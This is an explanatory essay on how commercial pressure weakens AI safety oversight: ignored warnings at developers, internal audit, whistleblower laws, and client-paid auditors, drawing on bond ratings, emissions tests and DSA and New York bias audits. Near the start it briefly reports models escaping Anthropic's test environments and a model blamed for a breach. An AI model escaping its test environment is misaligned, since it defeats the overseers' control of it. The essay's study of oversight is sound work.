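
### Why a developer may want bad news

If a company hears about a fault before launch, it can usually fix it more cheaply than after an accident. Accidents also drive away customers, attract regulators' attention and make it harder to recruit safety researchers. Marcus expects that anyone who sues OpenAI over its agents will use the ignored warnings as key evidence. An executive who anticipates such a lawsuit has a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to discourage employees from putting them in writing.

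OpenAI's conduct after the breach is consistent with both motives. The company admitted in a published report that it had missed signals, but according to the House Democrats, it did not mention the two employees' warnings in its 31 August reply to their earlier questions. By late October, according to the lawmakers, it had also taken the expensive step of pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

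On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, although Anthropic had earlier disclosed escapes from its own test environments. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The release pause is probably better evidence than the training delay that the company will give up revenue for safety.

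The delay will do little to slow the technology. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and competitors do not have to wait. The delay could still hurt the company, and six extra weeks of security work may be valuable. But Anthropic's own chief executive announced this delay, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a tester wants a delay and the chief executive does not.

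### Safeguards inside the company

An internal audit team checks whether a company follows its own procedures and reports to the board instead of the managers it audits. Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that AI developers need one, partly because a board that hears only from executives may underestimate the risks. Such a team could compare a tester's original report with the version that executives saw and ask who removed what, without repeating the safety tests.

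The team is independent only if the board also decides its head's pay and dismissal. Career hopes can also undermine that independence, since an auditor who hopes to work for the head of product next year has a reason to be lenient. In a 2015 study of US companies, Margaret Christ and colleagues found weaker financial reporting where companies used internal audit as a route into management.

Boards are also vulnerable to pressure. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, so many of them had money at stake. They may also have trusted Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision.

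Executives may also receive a correct warning and not act on it, a problem that authority to stop a release addresses. OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to delay launches in 2024. A veto is hard to use because its holder is blamed for the delay, while nobody sees the accident it prevented. Requiring a signature before each launch is easier on the person responsible, because the release can't go ahead until someone vouches for it. Thresholds agreed in advance also help, because the tester only has to report a number, but competition can loosen them. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

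To keep pay independent of the launch, a company can give safety staff a fixed salary and base bonuses on the quality of testing instead of on keeping to the schedule. EU banking law already requires banks to pay risk-control staff independently of the results of the business they oversee. Replacing shares with cash would remove the main financial penalty for speaking up, but staff would also lose a shareholder's interest in avoiding a scandal. A cheaper step would be to let safety staff keep their unvested shares unless an independent panel confirms misconduct. In the earlier example, this would lower the threshold for reporting from 15 per cent back to 5 per cent. It would not help anyone who mainly worries about losing a promotion or the goodwill of colleagues.

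A protected reporting channel lets employees bypass a manager who does not want to hear their concerns. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, but two years later the problem was that executives had heard a warning and carried on. A channel is more useful if the recipient must answer with reasons and send the board a copy. Some protection from dismissal would also help. EU banking law bars a bank from removing its head of risk management without approval from the board members who supervise management. AI developers could give their head of safety the same protection and extend it to the researchers who do the testing.

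### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports with directors at least quarterly.

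The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Unless they are reporting a violation of the law itself, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A tester who only thinks that a test period was too short may not qualify. The two OpenAI employees emailed executives, who are among the recipients the law lists for protected reports, but the law would not have required the executives to take their advice. METR and Redwood Research are not among the listed recipients.

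In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It applies to current staff, former employees and contractors, and if a whistleblower disputes a dismissal, the employer has to justify it. Whistleblowers can go public if authorities fail to act on a report or if the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports through an online tool. Someone employed in San Francisco can use the tool, but would probably find it hard to bring a European claim against an American employer. The protection also depends on a suspected violation of EU law, and Constantin points out that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for the Hugging Face breach.

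US federal law offers no general protection for people who report AI risks. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to government officials or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law, and many dangerous AI practices are legal. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect people who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The bill mainly protects reports to the government or within the company, so an employee who shared a concern with an outside evaluator without the company's permission would still be taking a risk.

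## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

Outside auditors don't have launch deadlines or unvested shares in the company, but most of them want the client to hire them again. Under the client-pays model, the audited company chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and can pick someone else next year. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the same arrangement in financial auditing, where companies hire, pay and sometimes fire the auditors who are supposed to protect investors. Job applicants, patients and regulators who rely on an AI audit, like those investors, need an honest report but have no say in who writes it.

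### Audit capture

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission independent audits. While the EU was still negotiating the law, *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) warned of audit capture, in which these platforms could use their market power against their own auditors, who might then overlook or play down risks to society.

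In the interview *Powerful Platforms Should Be Regulated* (Laux and Sutcliffe, 2022), Laux explains how platforms could capture their auditors. Only a few companies run very large platforms, and they choose their auditors, so an auditor who wants work may have to go along with what they want. The platforms also hold the data the auditor needs. Auditors with data science skills who want to change jobs will probably find the best-paid ones in the industry they audit. University researchers can feel similar pressure even when the platform doesn't pay them, because access to its internal data is a great advantage in the academic job market.

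Removing one of these dependencies would not remove the others. If a regulator picked the auditor, for example, the platform would still control the data and might still be the auditor's next employer.

Laux also expects platforms to rehire auditors whose work they liked, until a few firms dominate the market. Laux's example is the credit rating business before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when three agencies with over 90 per cent of the market gave inflated ratings to securities based on risky mortgages.

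This was a theoretical argument, made before any audits had taken place under the DSA. The final law did leave the choice of auditor to the platforms, as Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* points out. A company that commissions an AI audit voluntarily can usually also decide what the auditor examines and whether anyone else sees the report.

### Tailoring a report without lying

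An auditor who wants to please a client rarely has to write anything false. Suppose a company uses AI to shortlist applicants for warehouse and office jobs, and hires an auditor to check whether the system treats women fairly. The agreed test is that women's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of men's.

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
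| Warehouse jobs | 100 of 400 (25%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 72% |
| Office jobs | 40 of 100 (40%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 95% |
| All jobs | 140 of 500 (28%) | 170 of 500 (34%) | 121% |

The system fails the test for warehouse jobs. But an auditor who reports only the bottom row can truthfully write that it shortlists women more often than men. Women do better overall because most of them applied for office jobs, where the system shortlists a larger share of applicants.

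The client can get a favorable result by choosing lenient criteria, such as a rule that the auditor should compare men and women across all jobs together. It can also narrow the scope, so that the contract covers only office jobs or only a version of the software that the company is about to replace. The auditor can leave out tests that might cause trouble, such as a comparison of older and younger women, and nobody will notice the omission.

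Even if the warehouse figure reaches the report, the auditor can describe it more mildly, writing "selection rates vary by job type" instead of "the system disadvantages women who apply for warehouse jobs". Clients often see a draft, and one might ask the auditor to move the figure to an appendix without readers of the published version knowing about the request.

Each of these steps can be innocent. No budget covers every test, and clients need to see drafts because auditors get facts wrong. With only 100 women applying for warehouse jobs, the gap in the table could be due to chance, and a careful auditor would mention that. But an auditor hoping for another commission may think of this explanation sooner when the results make the client look bad than when they make it look good.

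AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, uses the term "audit-washing" for audits in which contracted auditors adopt their own methods and standards. It prefers auditors who have no contract with the company, but it has an interest in the matter because it carries out audits of this kind itself. Auditors without a contract also usually have to work with what they can observe from outside.

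Criteria supplied by the client also make bias psychologically easier for an auditor to accept. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites experiments in which people were more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. In a financial audit, the client draws up the accounts and the auditor only decides whether they are acceptable. An AI auditor is in much the same situation when the client supplies the fairness measure.

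### When tailoring pays

The usual economic account of auditors' independence comes from *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981). An auditor who already knows a client's business can earn a profit on each later audit, because a new auditor would first have to spend time learning how the company works. The client has power over the auditor because the auditor wants to keep that profit. But the auditor also earns profits from other clients and could lose them if a dishonest report came to light. That risk discourages dishonest reporting, especially at large audit firms, which have more to lose than small ones.

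A simple version of this reasoning is that a self-interested auditor gains from tailoring a report if

*Δ* × *m* × *A* > *π* × *R*

where *Δ* is the added risk of dismissal after a bad report and *m* the yearly profit from the client. The annuity factor *A* converts several years of profit into a single sum today. On the right, *π* is the chance that someone exposes the tailoring and *R* the auditor's loss if that happens.

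Suppose the client brings the auditor a profit of 1 million a year and would otherwise stay for five years. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, *A* is 3.79, so the client is worth 3.79 million. If a bad report raises the risk of dismissal by 60 percentage points (*Δ* = 0.6), avoiding one is worth 2.27 million to the auditor. Suppose also that one tailored report in ten is discovered (*π* = 0.1), and that all the auditor's other clients then leave.

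An auditor with 19 other clients of the same size would lose 72 million if exposed, or an average of 7.2 million per tailored report. That is far more than the 2.27 million at stake, so the auditor would lose money by tailoring. An auditor with only two other clients would lose an average of 0.76 million per tailored report, so it would gain from tailoring.

If all clients are equally profitable, *m* and *A* cancel out. Tailoring is then profitable whenever the auditor has fewer than *Δ* / *π* other clients (six in this example). An auditor of very large AI companies or platforms may struggle to find six other clients of that size.

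The threshold depends heavily on *π*, the chance of exposure. False accounts often come to light when a company goes bankrupt. A biased hiring system can run for years without a comparable event to expose it, and outsiders without access to the data cannot repeat the audit. If *π* is 2 per cent instead of 10, the auditor needs 30 other clients for honesty to be more profitable, or 60 if only half of them would leave after a scandal.

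Having many clients does less to keep an auditor honest if some of them also buy other services. In the example with 19 other clients, suppose the audited company also buys consulting that earns the auditor another 4 million a year, and would take all its business elsewhere after a bad report. Avoiding the bad report would then be worth 11.4 million to the auditor, more than the expected loss of 7.2 million from exposure.

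The big accounting firms sell many kinds of services, and Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect them to play a large part in auditing algorithms under EU and British platform law. They warn that subcontracting, varied business interests and tight timelines could weaken the methods that researchers have developed. A subcontractor may omit a test because it is rushed or because it wants to please the client, and readers of the audit report cannot easily tell which.

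The calculation also treats the firm as a single person. Moore and colleagues point out that even if a firm could survive losing any one client, individual partners' careers depend heavily on particular accounts. A partner whose main client is one large AI developer depends on that client much as a very small firm would.

Finally, *R* is large only if the other clients want an auditor whom readers trust. A company that needs an audit just to satisfy a legal requirement may not mind a lenient auditor, and might even prefer one.

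### Underpricing and opinion shopping

The value of repeat business can influence an auditor before the first contract. Underpricing, or low-balling, means offering the first audit at a discount in the hope of earning the money back later. In the example above, an auditor could lose up to 3.79 million on the first audit and still break even if the client stays for another five years.

Nothing the auditor reports can undo that loss, so a strictly rational auditor would consider only future profits. In practice, a partner who won the client with a big discount may have to explain to colleagues why the account never made money. According to Moore and colleagues, the evidence that underpricing makes auditors more compliant is mixed. A very low fee also affects the audit more directly, because it pays for fewer hours and therefore fewer tests.

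Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor who will give the desired verdict. A company can switch auditors after a critical report, and Moore and colleagues cite two studies in which companies became more likely to switch after receiving one. It can also ask several auditors in advance how they would judge a doubtful case.

A company can get a system approved by consulting several auditors, even if none of them tailors its judgement to please the company. Suppose a system is borderline, and each auditor, judging honestly and independently, has a 30 per cent chance of approving it. A company that consults five auditors then has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one who approves. Readers see only that auditor's report, unless the company has to disclose which others it consulted.

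### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

The best measurements of these effects come from older businesses, such as bond rating, in which agencies like Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the early 1970s, the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds, at about the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

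Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain the rise, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

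S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the conflict of interest caused the increase.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) offers a more favourable interpretation. A company has a contract with the agency it pays, so it may share more confidential information with that agency. Bonsall found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely than investor-paid ones in predicting defaults, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. On this view, S&P's ratings rose because it had learned good news that investors did not have.

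The two studies agree that ratings rose but disagree about why. The increase was concentrated in high-fee bonds, which supports Jiang and colleagues, although issuers of those bonds may also have had more information to give the agency. Both effects could have operated at once. An AI company that trusts its auditor may likewise hand over more data, so an outsider who sees a favourable report from a well-paid auditor cannot assume that the payment bought it.

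In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare industries.

Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and they predicted defaults less well. In one calculation, where competition was weak, companies with a poor S&P rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a good one. Where competition was strong, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The increase in ratings was modest. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in five moved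 up a single step, or one in nine with stricter controls. The effect was stronger for companies with a lot of debt, which have more reason to care about their rating.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested several possibilities and found that Fitch's share was unrelated to how fast an industry's borrowing grew. Companies' accounts predicted defaults as well where Fitch had a large share as they did elsewhere, so defaults were not generally harder to predict in those industries. Opinion shopping is also an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

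Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the agencies' expected future profits, which made a good reputation worth less to them (a smaller *R*). But lower profits also give agencies less reason to please each client, and in the simple version of the formula the two effects cancel. Competition may have mattered at least as much by making it easier for issuers to switch agencies, which raises *Δ*.

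Laux fears a market with too few auditors, but bond ratings got worse when a third large agency joined the first two. If companies choose their own auditors, having more to choose from may make it easier to find a lenient one.

Competition does not always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurers improved after a second agency entered the market. Competition also had positive effects among stock analysts, whose forecasts investors can soon check and who are paid indirectly by the investors they advise. An AI auditor competing for clients is more like a rating agency than a stock analyst, because its findings are harder to check quickly and the companies it audits pay it.

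### Rival garages and vehicle emissions tests

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. Drivers choose the garage, and most want their car to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests that 11,423 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010.

About 93 per cent of cars passed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, so about one in 100 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times that effect. Drivers were also less likely to return the following year if many other garages were nearby.

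Garages in busy areas might have been better at repairs, or their customers might have had cleaner cars. To test these explanations, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that universities, utilities and public authorities ran for their own vehicles. These garages had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

Inspectors could manipulate results more easily for cars built before 2001 because of a difference in the testing rules. Competition raised the pass rate of these cars but had almost no effect on newer ones, which also suggests that garages were cheating rather than doing better repairs.

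New garages responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones. The state fixed the price of a test, so they could not attract customers with a discount. Nearly three-quarters of the new garages stopped testing within two years. Most AI auditing firms are also new, but they can compete on price.

Having many clients keeps an auditor honest only if those clients want honest reports. DeAngelo's argument seems to imply that a garage with hundreds of customers would not risk its licence for any one of them. But a reputation for leniency probably attracts more drivers than it puts off, and only the state punishes it. When clients don't want honest reports, the regulator has to provide most of the deterrent.

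The parallel with AI has limits. A car is small and standard, so a mechanic can secretly help it pass a test in minutes, while the audit of an AI system is a long report that critics may study. But a car test measures something fairly definite, whereas an AI auditor often has to decide what to measure, which leaves much more room to be lenient without breaking any rule.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

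The formula describes an auditor who weighs the profit from a client against the risk of exposure. Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that most auditors make no such deliberate calculation. In what they call moral seduction, honest professionals gradually come to see things as the client does while believing they are still independent.

In one hypothetical case, an auditor's standards slip over four years. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice that is only just permissible. The next year, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor allows it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation in the hope that the client will soon correct it. By the fourth, the two are hiding the problem together, though nobody ever decided to commit fraud.

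*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm on five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half were told that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts in 29 per cent of cases and the second in 21 per cent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.037).

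A single line of text produced this effect, with no real client and no fee. The auditors also had reasons to be wary, since the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. But when they stated what the correct accounting figures would be, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

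In a second experiment, members of the public acted as advisers to the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. The researchers then asked them for a private estimate of the company's value and promised extra pay to anyone who came close to the figure given by independent experts. The experts' figure was $14 million, while sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimate by about $0.1 million, but their average was more than $4 million below the experts' figure.

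Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of the result, and some could hope for future business from the person they advised. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates. But with only 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The prospect of repeat business affected what advisers told their clients. Only 17 per cent of those hoping for more work endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others. But two-thirds of the changes suggested by those hoping for more work were even more favourable to the client, so their lower endorsement rate was not a sign of independence.

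If working for someone is enough to cause bias, a fixed fee will not remove it. Changing who appoints the auditor could do more. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changed both who appointed the auditors and how they were paid. Penalties would also work less well than the formula implies, because auditors who believe their report is fair do not expect anyone to expose it as biased.

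Sincere bias is also hard to prove, because auditors who have persuaded themselves that the client is right will not write an incriminating memo. In hearings in 2000, US regulators looked for an email or memo showing that an accounting firm had knowingly bent an audit to protect its consulting work. The industry replied that there was no evidence of a single such case. Moore and colleagues compare looking for such a case to asking for proof that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer.

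### How far reputation protects an audit

Defenders of the client-pays model reply that auditors sell credibility and would be foolish to ruin it for one client. Rating agencies have said the same about themselves. Becker and Milbourn quote Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, as saying that in his business "reputational capital is more important". But in a 2007 presentation to the company's board, McDaniel complained that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*). He explained that issuers wanted high ratings and that investors who already held a bond did not want it downgraded.

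Research on accountants gives the reputation argument more support. By 1999, consulting and other non-audit services brought in 66 per cent of the major accounting firms' revenue. If fees corrupt auditors, those who earned large non-audit fees from a client should have been more lenient. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported in 2002 that companies paying relatively high non-audit fees manipulated their earnings more. But Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew showed a year later that the result depended on how one measured fees and manipulation. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling company might fail.

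Some auditors are stricter with important clients. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies in which auditors reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the local office. An office that depends on one big company also has the most to fear from lawsuits if that company collapses. In the formula, an important client can raise *R* as well as *m*.

These studies cannot settle whether client payment biases audits, because every company in them paid its own auditor. They test whether auditors who earn more from a client are more lenient than those who earn less. If auditors slightly favor any client that hires them, as the Big Four experiment suggests, they may be about as lenient with a client that pays one million as with one that pays three. The bond study by Jiang and colleagues is a more direct test, since it compares ratings before and after the rating agency's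 customer changed.

Researchers also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson wanted more data before any major reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a profitable system.

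Arthur Andersen's work for Enron offers evidence for both sides. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, over half of it for work other than auditing, but that was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By DeAngelo's argument, a firm with thousands of other clients should have resisted pressure from this one. Andersen had a group of internal experts whose job was to keep its auditors honest, but senior managers overruled their advice on Enron. Enron mattered far more to the partners in charge of its account than to the firm as a whole. After Enron collapsed, clients deserted Andersen and the firm broke up. The loss of reputation was as severe as DeAngelo's argument requires, but it came too late to protect Enron's shareholders.

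Reputation is also a better check on auditors when readers can compare an auditor's judgement with someone else's. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded higher interest on bonds when the rating paid for by the issuer was more favourable than one paid for by investors. These investors could protect themselves because they had a second opinion and could ask for a better price, but someone turned down by a hiring system usually has no second opinion and no price to negotiate.

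## Audits of online platforms and hiring software

Since 2023, large online platforms in the EU and New York City employers that screen applicants with software have had to pay for audits of their algorithms. The published audit reports allow a first test of whether companies capture the auditors they pay. A client replacing a critical auditor with a milder one is stronger evidence of capture than a lenient report alone, which can also result from vague rules or an auditor's poor grasp of the technology.

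### Who audits the platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo these audits at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after the audit. The same auditor can serve for at most ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

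These rules barely reduce the value of repeat business. After a first DSA audit, the same firm can carry out nine more. With the yearly profit of 1 million and the interest rate from the earlier example, those nine audits would be worth 5.76 million to the firm, and the platform can replace the firm after any of them.

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, published in 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

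Auditors hired by the platforms gave most services a negative overall opinion, but this is less harsh than it looks, because one failed obligation is normally enough for such an opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports negative overall opinions for about 84 per cent of services in the first round and for 19 of 23 in the second. Of the conclusions on individual obligations, only 11 per cent were negative in the first round and 6 per cent in the second.

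KPMG, which sells these audits, calls this a steady improvement. But its percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so a platform's record improves if the auditor abstains instead of reaching a negative conclusion. The second round also included four services audited for the first time.

Auditors were much more willing to fail a client on some duties than on others. In the second round, 43 per cent of reports contained a negative conclusion on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest the decision. In the first round, X was the only platform to receive a negative conclusion on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. Article 16(5) is more precise than Articles 34 and 35, which suggests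 that vague rules explain much of the leniency. But a finding of late notification is also less embarrassing for the client than a finding that it neglected a danger to the public.

Only part of the third round had appeared by 1 December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites, and FTI rejected that argument.

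According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission designated the chatbot ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI will also have to commission these audits in future rounds.

### What the platform auditors left out

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* identifies five weaknesses in the audits: auditors left gaps where the Commission was investigating, used criteria with little substance, did little testing, treated systemic risks superficially and were reluctant to judge recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see.

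EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six in its audit of TikTok. EY said the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditors had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a provision for this reason, and points out that EY described Facebook as fully cooperative.

Albert traces the practice to a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, and suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The big firms apply the policy to all their clients, so it is probably not meant to favour any one client. But it suits the platforms, and as of December 2025 the Commission had not formally objected.

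The audit criteria had little substance because auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation and let Meta define ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook sets the threshold at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no instance of EY telling Facebook that one of its definitions was inadequate.

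This approach can miss an obvious violation. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching back to the profiled feed. EY did not mention the problem, though it could have found it by choosing the non-profiled feed, closing the app and reopening it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make the user's choice last. Meta appealed.

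Auditors mostly judged systemic risks by checking paperwork and procedures. X's 2026 risk assessment shows the weakness of this method. The Commission is investigating whether X's Grok chatbot generated sexual images of people without their consent. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledges in the assessment that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but treats this mostly as a risk from images made elsewhere. An auditor who checks only that the document covers the risk could accept this.

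EY had access to the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender systems and checked that they matched what YouTube tells the public, but it declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. Holznagel calls this a white flag. The refusal is not clear evidence that EY lacked the skill, since a firm that wanted to limit its liability would write the same thing.

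In their defence, the auditors can point to the Commission's regulation on DSA audits, which requires them to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. It makes tests of algorithms mandatory only where the auditor has reasonable doubts. There is also no settled benchmark for an adequate risk assessment. Holznagel replies that the auditors' task is to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it, and that journalists, researchers and whistleblowers have given them plenty of reasons for doubt.

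The lack of common standards appears to matter even for a duty as narrow as the one in the influencer rules. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms' tools for labelling paid posts. The auditors found all eight compliant, although they interpreted the duty differently and some tested compliance more thoroughly than others.

### X replaces its auditor

Although the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, FTI judged X's handling of systemic risks, which the accounting firms had said an auditor could not do. FTI found the handling inadequate and said X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but did not provide it.

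X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the open investigation and the possibility that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. As the group advises, BDO gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on individual duties in X's second audit, but the overall opinion was still negative because of the number of open investigations.

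X's switch from FTI to BDO is the clearest sign of capture in the DSA audits so far. It broke no rule, and X may have had other reasons, such as price. But BDO belonged to the group, so it was predictable that the firm would give no opinion on the duties where FTI had been most critical.

Of the 19 services audited in the first round, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second, although nearly all 19 had received at least one negative conclusion. Pornhub kept FTI after a bad report. Platforms seem to tolerate criticism of details, and at least one tolerates criticism on a central issue. Even so, auditors will probably remember what happened to FTI at X when they decide how to treat their next large client.

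### Audit opinions and the Commission's findings

The Commission has since reached its own conclusions about several of the same companies.

| Company | First audit | The Commission's findings |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | KPMG: no conclusion on systemic risks | Failed to assess and reduce systemic risks; €550 million fine in July 2026 |
| Meta (Facebook) | EY: no conclusion on researchers' access to data or on parts of the system for reporting illegal content | Preliminary finding of a breach on both, October 2025 |
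| TikTok | KPMG: no conclusion on researchers' access to data | Preliminary finding of a breach, October 2025 |
| X | FTI: negative on systemic risks | €120 million fine in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties; systemic risks still under investigation at that time |
| Temu | No published report as of December 2025 | €200 million fine in 2026 |

AliExpress's fine is the largest so far under the DSA and covers conduct until at least June 2025, according to Corder's (2026) *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. The company calls the fine disproportionate. The findings against Meta and TikTok were provisional, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*.

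The table contains no case in which an auditor approved something that the Commission later condemned. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook and TikTok had declined to judge compliance with the duties in question, so the comparison cannot show that they judged wrongly. But because KPMG abstained, people who read its report in 2024 could not learn from it whether AliExpress was managing the risks for which it later received a record fine.

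### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but either can pay for the audit.

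The audit compares how often the tool selects men and women, members of different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Black women. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the term "disparate impact audit" because the test covers only one kind of bias. The audit does not cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks good workers. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can legally keep using a tool with poor results as long as it publishes them.

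An auditor who only calculates ratios has less room to please a client than one who has to interpret "systemic risk", but the choice of data still leaves some. The city's rules allow vendors to combine data from several employers, which can hide a gap at one of them, as the combined figures for warehouse and office jobs did in the earlier example.

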